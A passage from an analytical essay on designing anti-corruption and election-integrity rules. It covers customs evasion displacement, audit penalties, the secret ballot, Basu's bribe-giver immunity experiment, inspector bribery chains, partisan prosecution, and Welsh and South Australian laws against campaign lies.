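| Owes 50 in duty | Splitting | 12.5 | Splitting | 8.3 |
| Owes 100 in duty | Splitting | 50 | Processing zone | 80 |

The small importer smuggles less, because a front company would cost more than it saved. The large importer used to make a profit of 25 by splitting shipments and would now make only 16.7. He can make 20 by using the processing zone instead, and once he has paid to set that up, he smuggles more than before. Yang's data fit this account, since more imports moved to the zones when tariffs and import volumes were high. Inspectors should therefore expect the offenders with the most at stake to be the first to find another method.

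*Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008), a companion study by the same author, reports more hopeful results from the same kind of reform. Countries that hired private firms to inspect imports later collected much more import duty, while growth in other tax revenues hardly changed. So displacement can cancel the gain from one tightening of the rules even if the programme as a whole is worthwhile.

Vice can also shift to a form that hurts honest people more. According to *Displacing corruption*, bribes to customs officials for help evading duty fell by 60% after a tariff cut, but the average bribe per transaction rose by 70% as officials turned from collusion to coercion. An honest importer can refuse to collude, but she can't easily avoid an official who holds up her goods until she pays a bribe.

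Brazil's lottery may have avoided much of this problem by also choosing at random which government projects auditors inspect, so a mayor could not tell which spending would escape inspection. Avis and colleagues tested for displacement and found no shift among embezzlement, rigged purchasing and inflated invoices, and no change in how municipalities divided their budgets.

### Officials who stop making decisions

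Auditors sometimes blame honest people. Suppose they inspect one official in ten and wrongly find against 5% of the honest officials they inspect. An honest official who starts a project then expects to lose 0.45 from a mistaken verdict if the penalty is 90, and 0.95 if it is 190. If starting the project would bring her 0.7 in credit with her superiors, she goes ahead under the lighter penalty but finds a reason to wait under the heavier one, so the public loses the project while her audit record stays clean.

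The Javanese audits show how such verdicts might come about. Most findings concerned procedure, and an honest but disorganised official can lose a receipt as easily as a corrupt one. If the penalty for a missing receipt had been prison, sensible people might have refused to manage the road. Olken's experiment could not detect this kind of caution, because the villages heard about the audits only after they had chosen their projects and the money had been approved.

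A designer can look for signs of excessive caution among officials in unspent budgets, slower purchasing and routine decisions referred to superiors. A rise in any of these after a penalty goes up is a warning, especially in offices whose earlier audits were clean. More accurate inspections would help, as would reserving heavy penalties for cases with evidence of private gain. Brazil's auditors already record procedural faults separately from serious irregularities, so the two can be punished differently.

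### Telling less vice from less detected vice

Because better inspections find more offences, a successful reform can look like a failure. Suppose officials commit 200 offences a year and inspectors detect 10% of them. If a reform cuts offences to 150 and raises detection to 30%, recorded offences rise from 20 to 45. In the inspection game, by contrast, raising the penalty halved the number of offenders caught without reducing vice.

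Brazil's court records present the same difficulty. Courts convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 and more than 400 in 2009. By then prosecutors could use the audit reports, so the increase is weak evidence that mayors had become more corrupt.

An independent measure solves this problem if it detects the same share of offences before and after the reform, or in places with and without it. Suppose researchers independent of the inspectors find two fifths of all offences, and count 80 before the reform and 60 after it. Their count falls by a quarter, as does the true number of offences. They don't need to know what share they find, as long as it stays the same. They can also compare their counts with the official ones to see how detection by inspectors has changed. If inspectors recorded a quarter as many offences as the researchers before the reform and three quarters as many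 afterwards, their detection rate has tripled.

Olken's engineers provided such a measure. They used the same methods in every village, and nobody told the villagers beforehand that they were coming. Olken also had four short test roads built and measured in the same way, to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals. He also checked aspects of quality that cost little, such as the shape of the rocks and the slope of the road. These had not improved, so the audits had probably reduced theft rather than attracted better builders.

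Asking the villagers how corrupt the project was would have been cheaper, but their answers would have been misleading. Their suspicions were related to inflated prices but hardly at all to inflated quantities. Officials in these villages reported prices accurately and stole by exaggerating quantities.

Where an independent survey costs too much, a designer can have the same inspectors examine two randomly chosen groups, as in Brazil. The comparison works only if neither group has become better than the other at hiding its offences. Avis and colleagues argue that this condition held in Brazil, partly because corruption also fell in neighbouring towns, which had not been audited and so had no chance to learn from an audit what auditors look for.

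Audits can also distort the comparison by affecting nearby towns that aren't audited. Comparing the two groups understates the audits' effect if the unaudited towns also become more honest, as in Brazil, and overstates it if they become more corrupt, as in Puerto Rico. Olken reduced this risk by giving every study village in a subdistrict the same treatment, since officials within a subdistrict talk often. He found no sign that audits affected villages in neighbouring subdistricts.

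Even a good independent measure covers only the vice it was designed to detect. The engineers in Java could not have learned from digging up roads that officials were hiring their relatives. Olken found that out from a separate household survey, which asked people whether they had worked on the road and whether they were related to anyone in charge of it.

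## Breaking up corrupt deals, including deals with inspectors

No court will enforce a bribe, so someone who pays a voter, a licensing clerk or an auditor needs his own way to check that he got what he paid for. Afterwards, each of them has to trust the other to keep quiet. Rules that make it harder for the briber to check what he got, or for either person to trust the other to keep quiet, can prevent corrupt deals even where inspectors rarely find them.

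### Votes that the buyer cannot check

Until 1872, voters in British parliamentary elections announced their choice aloud in front of officials and party agents, and a clerk wrote it down beside their name and address. A candidate who had bought a vote could easily check it by having someone listen. The Ballot Act of 1872 introduced paper ballots, which were put in a box. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016) explain in *An Introduction to Special Issue* that a properly secret ballot lets voters keep their choice private and also stops them from proving it to anyone, including a buyer they want to convince.

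Suppose a candidate values each extra vote of his lead at £2. If one of his opponent's supporters switches to him, his lead grows by two votes, so under open voting he would pay up to £4 for the switch. Under a secret ballot, the voter can take the money and vote as he had planned. If only one bribed voter in four keeps his word, a bribe adds half a vote to the lead on average and is worth £1. Paying the same voter to stay at home is worth £2, because it takes one vote from the opponent and party agents can still see who turns up. The candidate could also pay his own lukewarm supporters to vote, which his agents can check too. Secrecy therefore halves the most a bribe can be worth, from £4 to £2, though it doesn't end the trade. This helps an honest opponent even if nobody catches the buyer.

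*The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections* (Kam, 2017) tested this reasoning with bribe prices and campaign spending from over 500 parliamentary elections. Much of the information comes from petitions, legal complaints that losing candidates filed to overturn a result. The data fit the prediction that candidates would move their money from buying votes to buying turnout. Petitions cover only bribery that somebody complained about, so they are a better guide to prices and methods than to how much bribery there was.

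*Turnout and Rural Corruption* (Cox and Kousser, 1981) draws on newspaper stories from New York State, which suggest that party organisations there turned to paying people to stay at home. Turnout in the United States fell after the reform, but that alone is weak evidence that parties paid people not to vote. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015), which covers elections for state governor between 1870 and 1910, attributes the fall more to the design of the new ballots than to their secrecy.

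The details of voting matter because a vote buyer needs only one way to check that he got what he paid for. Under Britain's 1872 Act, illiterate voters could still tell the clerk their choice aloud, often with party agents in the room. American parties printed their own ballots in distinctive sizes and colours until the states took over the printing, starting in 1888. In Imperial Germany the chairman of the polling station, not the voter, put the ballot in the urn, which gave him several chances to find out what it said. Today a voter can photograph a marked ballot with a phone. The British Act did require officials to mix the papers from all the ballot boxes before counting them. If they had counted each village separately, a candidate could have offered a village money for a good result without checking anyone's vote.

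Because the secret ballot did not stop candidates from paying supporters to turn out, Parliament also restricted campaign spending through the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883. The Act capped what candidates could spend, made each of them account for it through a single agent, and banned some common expenses, such as hiring carriages to take voters to the polls. A cap limits payments whether or not anyone can prove what they bought. Declared spending fell from about £1.7 million in the general election of 1880 to about £1.0 million in 1885, although the electorate had nearly doubled. However, candidates declared these figures themselves, and the cap gave them a new reason to understate their spending.

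It is hard to say how much of the decline in bribery these two laws caused. *The Market for Votes in Victorian Britain* (2008), which also uses bribe prices, attributes the decline to earlier changes in the rules on petitions. In 1868 Parliament had transferred the trial of petitions from committees of its own members to judges. Aidt and Jensen, in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that countries adopted the secret ballot because rising incomes, growing cities and better schooling had made vote-buying uneconomical. If so, a country that adopts the secret ballot while its voters are still poor may see bribery fall less than it did in Britain.

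### Letting the person who paid report it

Corrupt deals are harder to check when both sides keep them secret. In *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, Kaushik Basu (2011), then chief economic adviser to the Indian government, discussed what he called harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund or a passport. Under Indian law at the time, both sides faced six months to five years in prison, so once the bribe was paid, both wanted to hide it. Basu proposed to make giving such a bribe legal, double the fine for taking one, and return the money to the giver if a court convicted the official. Someone who had paid for her passport and received it would then gain by reporting the official, and the official, expecting this, would not ask for a bribe.

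Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, tested the idea with 360 students in Hyderabad, each of whom played once, as an official or a citizen. If the official asked for nothing, both received 500 rupees. If he demanded a bribe, which could be up to 200 rupees, both lost 50, to represent the wider harm that corruption does. A citizen who refused to pay ended up with only 50. The chance of conviction was 5% if she paid quietly and 40% if she paid and reported it. A convicted official gave back the bribe and was left with 200 rupees. Under the existing type of law, so was the citizen. Under Basu's, she was left with 450. (Abbink and colleagues didn't double the official's fine, because they wanted to isolate the effect of immunity.)

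These rules imply the following average payoffs, in rupees, when the official demands 150.

| | Citizen pays quietly | Citizen pays and reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizen, if the law punishes both | 295 | 260 |
| Citizen, if it punishes only the official | 307.5 | 360 |
| Official, under either law | 580 | 440 |

Reporting costs the citizen 35 rupees under the old law and earns her 52.5 under the new one. An official who asks for nothing gets 500 rupees. Demanding a bribe adds 80 to that if the citizen keeps quiet and takes away 60 if she reports it. If every citizen pays, demanding a bribe stops being profitable once more than 57% of them report it.

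The share of citizens who chose to pay and report rose from 25% to 59%. The share of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 38% to 24%, but this effect is much less certain than the effect on reporting. Each version of the game had only 45 officials, so the drop amounts to six people, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.08).

Critics of the proposal expected officials to take revenge. The economist Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*, also objected that Basu had not explained how courts would tell harassment bribes from other kinds. Abbink and colleagues tested the threat of revenge by letting an official who escaped conviction spend 50 rupees to cost the citizen 150. 44% of officials did so, though they gained nothing from it. Bribe demands rose back to 38%, and only 42% of citizens reported, according to one of the experimenters in a column for the website Ideas for India. At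 the actual rate of retaliation, reporting a demand for 150 rupees would still have earned a citizen about 13 rupees more on average than keeping quiet. Citizens may have overestimated the danger, or disliked the risk. Real officials can often do far more harm, for instance by cutting off someone's telephone, so whistle-blowers probably need anonymity, or a different official to deal with afterwards.

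The experiment did not support two other predictions. The journalist P. Sainath had argued that officials would demand bigger bribes to make up for the greater risk, but the average demand was 135 rupees under the new law and 152 under the old, a difference that could be due to chance. Dreze thought that making bribery legal for the giver might remove some of its stigma. The share of citizens who refused to pay was similar under the two laws (17% and 19%), although one laboratory session can't show how attitudes would change over years.

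Immunity also makes it safer to accuse an innocent official, or to threaten to. Basu suggested heavier penalties for blackmail and false charges, but these can also deter honest complaints. In the experiment, 60% of true reports failed to produce a conviction. If courts mistook one in ten of those for malicious accusations, a fine above 875 rupees would wipe out the citizen's gain from reporting a 150-rupee demand. The experiment did not test false accusations, because citizens could not accuse an official who had not demanded a bribe.

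Some people who pay harassment bribes will keep quiet even if reporting is safe and profitable. Basu mentioned agents who make a living paying bribes for clients and would lose their business if officials stopped trusting them. An official might also respond to the risk of being reported by doing less work. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo, whose analysis Abbink and colleagues summarise, concluded that the reform works better when officials are under pressure to perform and reporting places very little burden on citizens.

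Immunity for bribe-givers is a worse idea when the bribe buys something the payer should not have. A contractor who has bribed his way to a public contract doesn't want it investigated, even if he is immune. In an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu, which Abbink and colleagues describe, punishing only the official led to more corrupt deals of this kind, possibly because immunity helps to enforce the bargain. If an official takes the contractor's money and gives the contract to someone else, the contractor can threaten to report him without risking prison, so he can pay in advance with more confidence. Basu did not propose full immunity in such cases, though he favoured a heavier punishment for the official.

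In 2018 India amended its law to adopt part of Basu's proposal. Giving a bribe is now a separate offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but people whom an official compelled to pay are exempt if they report it within seven days. The law also exempts people who inform the police first and pay as part of a trap. The deadline weakens the incentive to report, because an official can take the money and hold on to a citizen's passport for eight days. If she reports him in time, she may never get the passport, but if she waits for it, she becomes liable again and both of them have an interest in staying silent. A longer deadline that began when she received the passport would avoid this.

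### Offices that compete and offices that block

A person entitled to a permit doesn't need to report a corrupt official if she can get the permit from another official. In her book *Corruption* (1978), the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman proposed giving several officials overlapping authority, so that applicants could avoid anyone who demanded a bribe. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1993), in an article also called *Corruption*, added that the effect of having more officials depends on whether an applicant needs approval from one of them or all of them.

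Suppose 100 firms want to open a business, and the right to do so is worth a different amount to each, spread evenly from 0 to 100. A firm goes ahead if the bribes total less than the right is worth to it.

| Arrangement | Total bribes per firm | Firms that open | Bribes collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One official issues the permit | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Either of two officials can issue it | 0 | 100 | 0 |
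| Each firm needs permits from two officials | 67 | 33 | 2,222 |
| Each firm needs permits from nine officials | 90 | 10 | 900 |

Two officials who can issue the same permit undercut each other until the bribe disappears, unless they agree not to. But when a firm needs a separate permit from each official, both ask for too much. An official who raises his bribe drives away some firms, and part of the resulting loss falls on the other official. With nine officials, only a tenth of the firms open, and the officials together collect less than a single corrupt boss would. Shleifer and Vishny saw this in Russia after communism, where the party no longer controlled the agencies and a new business had to pay each of them separately.

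Competition between officials makes it easier for qualified people to avoid bribes, but it also makes it easier for unqualified people to buy approval. If one official in five is corrupt and either of two can issue a driving licence, a good driver has to pay only if both are corrupt, which happens 4% of the time. A bad driver can buy a licence if either is corrupt, which happens 36% of the time. If both officials have to sign, these figures are reversed. Shleifer and Vishny similarly argued that officials who sell government property or waive taxes for a bribe give more away when they compete for customers. Competing offices therefore suit passports and business registrations, which the state should rarely refuse. For a large contract or a tax exemption, requiring a second signature is usually worth the risk of a second bribe.

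### Who inspects the inspectors

Inspectors can make corrupt deals too. Becker and Stigler's pay premium keeps an official honest only if somebody reports the bribes he takes, and an official who would lose a well-paid job has good reason to bribe that person to keep quiet. A second inspector could watch the first, but the second could also be bribed and would need watching too.

Leonid Hurwicz, who founded mechanism design, argued in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that a chain of guards can form a circle instead of going on forever. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If watching someone is enough to keep them honest, three guards suffice. He also thought that voters could act as the final guards by removing elected supervisors who tolerate corruption. Hurwicz believed that some people, whom he called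 "intervenors", have the integrity and the power to stop misconduct below them, but he did not think a system strictly needed them. In one of his examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, plausibly because the arrests would help their own careers.

The circle's obvious weakness is that the three guards can share the treasure. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studied a chain with a new inspector at every level and found that bribery can ruin it even if it happens only between neighbours. In an invented example, an official faces a fine of 100 if an inspector reports him. If her reward for reporting is 60, he can offer her 80 to forget what she found, and both are better off. To prevent this, her reward has to be at least 100. But for 100 she might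 accuse him without investigating. Suppose a second inspector exposes invented accusations 80% of the time. The fine for inventing one then has to be at least 125, or the first inspector would profit by doing it. An inspector who has lied will pay up to 125 for the second inspector's silence, so the second inspector's reward has to be 125, the fine for abusing it 156, and so on. By the twentieth inspector, the reward is about 6,900.

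If a chain of accusations grew long enough, the required reward would exceed the budget, and the report of the inspector at that level would no longer depend on the truth. The inspector below would then gain nothing by investigating honestly, and neither would anyone further down, including the first inspector, even though a chain would rarely get that long. Strulovici proved that, unless rewards can grow without limit, no inspector in the chain investigates and reports truthfully in any equilibrium free of bribery.

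This result assumes that inspectors care only about money or its equivalent, that investigations cost something and sometimes miss the truth, and that any two neighbours can make whatever deal benefits them both. The last assumption makes corrupt deals more reliable than they often are. An inspector who has taken a bribe to keep quiet might later demand more, and the person paying her may not know how much she would accept.

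Ortner and Chassang (2016), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose creating that uncertainty deliberately. Suppose a factory gains 10 by dumping waste and would lose 20 if the inspector reported it. If she hides the evidence, her superiors find out one time in ten and dismiss her. With a pay premium of 100, her expected loss from hiding it is 10, so the factory would have to offer her more than it gains by dumping. If the government instead gives the premium to a random half of the inspectors, and the factory can't tell which, a bribe of 10 or less works only on those without it. The factory then has an even chance of losing 20, and this expected loss of 10 cancels its gain even before it pays any bribe. A bigger bribe works on every inspector but costs more than the factory gains by dumping. The government therefore still deters dumping while spending half as much on premiums.

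Inspectors who get the premium can't easily prove it, since the others would claim to get it too, hoping for a larger bribe. Unequal pay for equal work could cause resentment, so Ortner and Chassang suggest superiors could instead vary how closely they check each inspector. They also found that the scheme doesn't always save money, because inspectors may already differ in ways the factory can't see.

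Evidence can also run out, which may make inspectors useless even if nobody bribes them. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) gives the example of a drug test with two blood samples, where testing a sample uses it up. No one can contradict the laboratory that tests the last sample, so if it doesn't care about the truth, it has no reason to do the work. Nobody can then use its result to judge the first laboratory, so that laboratory has no reason to do the work either. A thousand samples would not help, because everyone can foresee that they will eventually run out. Evidence in corruption cases often runs out too, since suspects can shred documents and intimidate witnesses.

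The argument assumes that investigators don't care about the truth, that they report one after another, that evidence is limited, and that the truth never comes out by itself. Each assumption suggests a remedy. Investigators can work separately and report at the same time, so that a central office can compare their answers, though somebody then has to check the central office. Designers can also prefer evidence that lasts, like the Javanese roads, where a second team of engineers could always dig more holes. A few honest people can also be enough. If everyone knows that an honest investigator will eventually look at the case, rewards and penalties based on her report can keep all the earlier investigators truthful. In Strulovici's account, she needs only some chance of being honest, but a chance of one in ten requires rewards and penalties about ten times as large.

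The theory supports the claim that institutions need virtuous people where evidence is scarce and inspectors can easily make deals, not everywhere. A few such people do the most good at the last stage, such as a final court of appeal. Voters are a doubtful substitute because they reacted little to most audit findings in Brazil and to the information they received in the coordinated trials.

### Enforcement against political rivals

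An inspector who takes no bribes may still take orders from the governing party. If she investigates only its opponents, stricter enforcement increases the advantage of vice, because the party's politicians can break the rules safely while honest challengers have to worry about false charges.

Convictions alone can't show this bias, since one party may really be more corrupt. Sanford Gordon (2009), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, tested for it in the United States by comparing sentences. A biased prosecutor will bring weaker cases against opponents than against allies, so the opponents she prosecutes should receive lighter sentences on average. Gordon found this pattern under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Further evidence suggested that the comparison overstated the bias under Clinton and understated it under Bush.

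The *Indian Express* reported in 2024 that 25 prominent politicians under investigation for corruption had joined India's governing party or its allies since 2014, and that 23 of them had then got some kind of reprieve, usually because the case stalled. The newspaper didn't compare them with similar politicians who stayed in opposition, and Indian cases often stall anyway, but slow courts alone are unlikely to explain 23 reprieves out of 25. An investigation that ends when a politician changes sides is also a corrupt deal, in which the government offers leniency instead of money.

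A partisan inspector's most useful power is choosing whom to investigate, and choosing cases by lottery removes it. Suppose a country has 100 mayors, half of them from the governing party, and audits ten. A fair draw would pick ten opposition mayors only about once in 1,700 tries, so a public lottery makes bias easy to spot as well as hard to arrange. Brazil chooses municipalities to audit this way. But someone still has to decide what to do about a tip-off against a particular minister, and prosecutors still choose which audit findings to pursue. Requiring prosecutors to publish their reasons whenever they drop a case above a certain size can limit their discretion.

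Governments can also share the power to appoint the head of an anti-corruption agency. In India, the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice or another senior judge form the committee that chooses the director of the Central Bureau of Investigation. The opposition member can be outvoted, as happened in January 2019, when the committee removed a director by two votes to one. Giving the opposition a veto would protect it better, but could leave the post empty for years. Two large parties that both have something to hide might also agree on a director who will investigate neither, which would hurt any smaller party that refuses to take bribes.

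Courts can stop a partisan charge from deciding an election if they act in time. Before Nigeria's 2007 presidential election, the electoral commission disqualified Vice-President Atiku Abubakar over corruption allegations that no court had tried. He had fallen out with President Olusegun Obasanjo. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to disqualify him and put him back in the race five days before the vote. He lost heavily, after campaigning without knowing whether he would be on the ballot. A rule that only a court conviction can bar a candidate, with a deadline for appeals well before the election, would have spared him that uncertainty.

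But judges may favour whoever is in power. In *Judicial Subversion*, Guilherme Lambais and Henrik Sigstad (2023) compared Brazilian mayoral candidates who faced misconduct charges and had narrowly won or lost an election. The two groups should have been about equally guilty, but courts convicted the winners much less often, even though mayors in Brazil have no direct say in judges' careers.

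## Penalising false campaign statements

A law against campaign lies has to be enforced within a few weeks, and whoever enforces it helps decide what candidates may tell voters. Mistakes and political bias can therefore do more damage than in a bribery case, which a court can take years to decide. Wales has committed to such a law before settling its terms. Since 27 June 2026, the *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026* has obliged Welsh ministers to prohibit false or misleading statements of fact intended to affect who wins a seat in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Ministers can decide which subjects, speakers and period the ban covers, whether a speaker must have known a statement was false, what exceptions to allow, and whether breaking the ban is a crime.

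Ministers will make these choices in an order, which the Senedd can approve or reject but not amend. The Act sets no deadline, but the minister who introduced it expected an order in time for the next election, in 2030. Some other provisions of the Act, which concern votes to remove sitting members, took effect on 1 November 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *New Senedd recall provisions come into force*). As of early December, ministers did not appear to have published a draft order on false statements.

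### What a wrong ruling costs

In the earlier example, two candidates are level in the polls, and a false accusation raises the accuser's chance of winning by five percentage points. Suppose only the man is willing to lie. A regulator rules on complaints before polling day, and each ruling against a candidate lowers that candidate's chance by ten points. If the regulator upholds 60% of complaints about lies, a lie raises his chance by five points, but the rulings lower it by six on average. He therefore stops lying, and the woman's chance returns to even.

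If the regulator upholds only 40% of complaints, the dishonest candidate still gains by lying, but his honest opponent now has a 49% chance of winning instead of 45%. A fine too small to deter him would not help her, but the ruling does because it loses him votes.

Regulators also make mistakes about true statements. Suppose this one wrongly upholds 5% of complaints about them. Each groundless complaint he files then loses her half a point on average. She could do the same to him, but she won't file complaints she knows to be groundless.

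| Complaints about lies upheld | Complaints about true statements upheld | Groundless complaints he files | Does he lie? | Her chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | – | – | Yes | 45% |
| 60% | 0% | 10 | No | 50% |
| 60% | 5% | 10 | No | 45% |
| 60% | 5% | 20 | No | 40% |
| 40% | 1% | 10 | Yes | 48% |
| 40% | 1% | 20 | Yes | 47% |

With a 5% error rate, 10 groundless complaints against the honest candidate cancel her whole gain from the rule, and 20 leave her worse off than without it. A regulator who counted only lies would still judge the rule a complete success.

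In the last two rows, the regulator demands stronger proof, so it punishes fewer lies but also condemns fewer true statements. The honest candidate is better off under this standard if her opponent files three or more groundless complaints. The right standard of proof therefore depends on how easily a candidate can file many complaints.

### Which statements to prohibit

A British law of 1983 already imposes a narrower ban in Welsh elections. It covers false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and false announcements that a candidate has withdrawn, but lying about a rival's policies is legal. In 2019, judges in London stopped a private prosecution of Boris Johnson over his claims about British payments to the European Union, and observed that Parliament had twice chosen not to pass a broader law.

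The new Welsh ban has to be broader, but nobody has yet said how broad. Julie James, then the Welsh government's senior law officer, said of deliberately deceptive false statements of fact that "it's actually quite hard to find such a statement." Many claims that mislead voters turn out on close reading to be opinions.

*When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable* (Barajas-Servin, 2026) proposes starting with three kinds of statement that an adjudicator can find false without judging political arguments. The first is false information about how to vote, such as the wrong polling date, which anyone can check against an official record. The second is a demonstrably false factual claim in material that a campaign controls, such as a leaflet that invents a criminal conviction. The third is synthetic impersonation, such as an artificial video of a candidate, where the adjudicator has to decide only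 whether the candidate said or did what the recording shows. Barajas-Servin would exclude forecasts of a manifesto's economic effects, because they rest on disputed assumptions, and broken promises, because they were rarely provably false when the candidate made them.

The proposal would still allow much dishonesty, including most lies about what a candidate plans to do. A candidate who can't print a false claim in a leaflet may still be able to make it in a speech. But as the example above shows, a narrow ban may help an honest candidate more than a broad one would, because a regulator will seldom make a mistake about the date of an election.

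South Australia has a broader law. Section 113 of its Electoral Act makes it an offence for an electoral advertisement to contain a purported statement of fact that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". Opinions and predictions are exempt, but they are hard to separate from statements of fact. SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* describes a ruling against the state's opposition leader, who had said that his party's energy policy would save households more than $300. The electoral commissioner found this misleading because many of the savings would have happened anyway. That may be right, but it depends on an estimate of what would happen without the policy, and economists disagree about such estimates. The commissioner also ruled against a senator from the other main party, who had accused his opponents of a secret plan to cut the state's tax revenue. The senator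 retracted his claim, while the opposition leader had not yet done so.

### Which speakers, and what they knew

In *Individual Member Accountability* (2025), the Senedd's Standards of Conduct Committee recommended an offence that applied to candidates and their election agents. A ban limited to them is easy to avoid, because a party, a wealthy supporter or an anonymous website can publish the lie instead. In the laboratory contest described earlier, cheating was highest among managers who paid nothing when their team was caught. The Act also lets ministers extend the ban to everyone, but then a voter who repeats a rumour to her neighbours might be committing an offence.

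South Australia's law regulates advertisements rather than people, which leaves private conversation alone. But it doesn't define "advertisement", and people accused of breaking it now cite different dictionaries to argue that a social media post isn't one. A workable rule might cover candidates, their agents and anyone who pays to publish or promote campaign material, and explicitly define advertisements to include paid posts.

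The speaker's state of mind matters because honest people also get facts wrong. Canada prohibits false claims about candidates on a fixed list of matters, such as criminal records, citizenship, education and membership of groups. In 2018 its parliament removed the word "knowingly" from the offence. As Barajas-Servin recounts, an Ontario court then held the provision unconstitutional, because someone can intend to affect an election without knowing that their statement is false. Parliament then restored the requirement that the speaker know the claim is false.

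Requiring proof that a candidate knew a statement was false protects an honest candidate who copies a wrong figure from a newspaper, but also a dishonest one who makes sure that nobody can prove what he knew. The Welsh Act suggests a compromise of prohibiting false statements made knowingly or recklessly, which could also cover a candidate who publishes an accusation without checking it.

Another solution is to require less proof for a correction than for a punishment. In South Australia, the commissioner can ask an advertiser to withdraw a statement without showing that the advertiser knew it was wrong. The commissioner decides on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An honest candidate who has made a mistake loses little by correcting it, provided the regulator doesn't accuse her of lying.

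### Who writes the ban and who applies it

The Welsh Act lets the government in office before the next election write the rules for its rivals' campaigns. The Senedd Legislation, Justice and Constitution Committee, in its *Report on the Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Bill* (2025), objected that ministers should never create a new crime by order. It warned that one government could define the offence so narrowly that it achieved little, and another so broadly that it stifled debate. The only body ministers must consult is the Electoral Commission. Lawyers from the Criminal Bar Association told a second committee that nobody could properly assess how an offence would affect the courts without knowing its terms, and that committee also called the approach inappropriate.

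James gave two reasons for leaving the details until later. Ministers could then fit the offence in with the other election offences, which are already set out in an order. And a hasty definition might restrict free speech unlawfully, which would take the whole bill outside the Senedd's powers. The first reason is a matter of convenience. The committee had a good answer to the second, that the danger comes from the content of a ban, whichever kind of law contains it. It asked the government to write the ban into the bill, and most of its members wanted the section deleted if it didn't, but the government did neither.

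The danger is smaller for now because Plaid Cymru, which pressed for the ban, governs with only 43 of the Senedd's 96 seats and needs votes from other parties to pass an order. Reform UK, now the main opposition with 34 seats, cast the only vote against the bill. An order that most other parties accept would be harder to use against one of them, but it could still favour all the established parties over newcomers.

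Ohio's experience shows what can happen when anyone can easily start proceedings. The state made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish a false statement about a candidate, and a state elections commission handled complaints. In 2010 the congressman Steve Driehaus complained about a billboard planned by the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group. It would have accused him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, because he had voted for that year's health-care law. The billboard's owner refused to display the message after Driehaus's lawyer threatened to sue. A commission panel then voted two to one that there was enough evidence to continue the case. Driehaus lost the election and dropped his complaint, so the group lost its billboard without a ruling on whether the accusation was false.

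The US Supreme Court allowed the group to challenge the law in 2014, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016. The judges objected that the commission might not rule before the election and had no way to throw out frivolous complaints at the start. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and companies that only carried other people's messages. The US Constitution protects political speech more strongly than the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the Senedd. A Welsh law with similar terms might therefore survive in court, but it would have the same practical faults.

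Dismissed complaints alone do not show that candidates are using a law to attack their rivals. *Chapter 6* of the state electoral commission's (ECSA) report on South Australia's 2022 election records 117 allegations of misleading advertising. ECSA found no breach in 83 cases, had too little evidence in ten, and acted on the other 24. Some of the failed complaints may have been tactical, but ECSA also describes complainants who misunderstood the law or ignored the instructions on the form.

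Better signs that a party is using the law as a weapon are that it announces its complaints to the press before anyone has ruled on them, files most of them in the last week of the campaign, or loses far more of them than its rivals do. The Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, used a similar law for the first time in 2024. The legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng found no evidence that parties had used it as a weapon, but there were very few complaints, and parties may need more than one election to learn how to exploit it. A small deposit, which the regulator returns unless a complaint is plainly groundless, would make bulk complaints more expensive without shutting out poorer candidates.

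### Ruling before polling day

ECSA aims to acknowledge a complaint within two business days and to settle most complaints within five. In 2022 it missed these targets in most cases. It can't investigate much itself, so it often has to ask the complainant for more evidence, ask the advertiser to respond, and then go back to the complainant. Some advertisers also disputed the wording or placement of a retraction, which delayed publication by several days.

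Even a regulator who meets a five-day target would be too slow at the end of a campaign. A ruling on a complaint filed the Wednesday before a Saturday election could come the following Wednesday, four days after the vote, and still meet the target. In the example above, suppose the regulator upholds 60% of complaints about lies but rules on only half of them before voters go to the polls. A lie then loses the liar three points on average instead of six, so lying again gains more than it loses. The final week would be the safest time to lie, and if a growing share of false claims were made in that week, it would be a sign that candidates had noticed.

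More staff would help. Earlier South Australian commissioners estimated that judging these complaints took up almost all their time, and the current one planned to double the number of investigators for the 2026 election, according to The Point's *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?* (2026). But a fair regulator has to hear both sides, which takes time however many staff it has. Elections ACT, the regulator in Canberra, warns candidates in its *Frequently asked questions* not to expect a ruling on every complaint before polling day ends. Barajas-Servin's narrower list would make a fast track easier, since an official could correct a false polling date within hours, while a disputed claim about a candidate's voting record might take longer than the campaign to resolve.

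### Corrections, penalties and lost seats

South Australia relies mostly on corrections. In the 24 cases where it acted, ECSA made nine requests for a retraction, 11 to stop publishing and two for other remedies, and issued two warnings. It referred nobody for prosecution. Over roughly the previous two decades, it had made at least 27 requests for withdrawal or retraction. The increase could reflect more lying, but it could also reflect more complaints, since alleged breaches of all kinds rose from 85 in 2018 to 218 in 2022.

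Mike Rann, a former premier of South Australia, said in the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising report Interview Summaries* (2024) that candidates fear the embarrassment of a public ruling as well as the penalty. He was less confident that penalties would deter groups backed by billionaires. Unlike a local candidate, who has to face the same voters again, a campaign group can dissolve after the election and return under another name.

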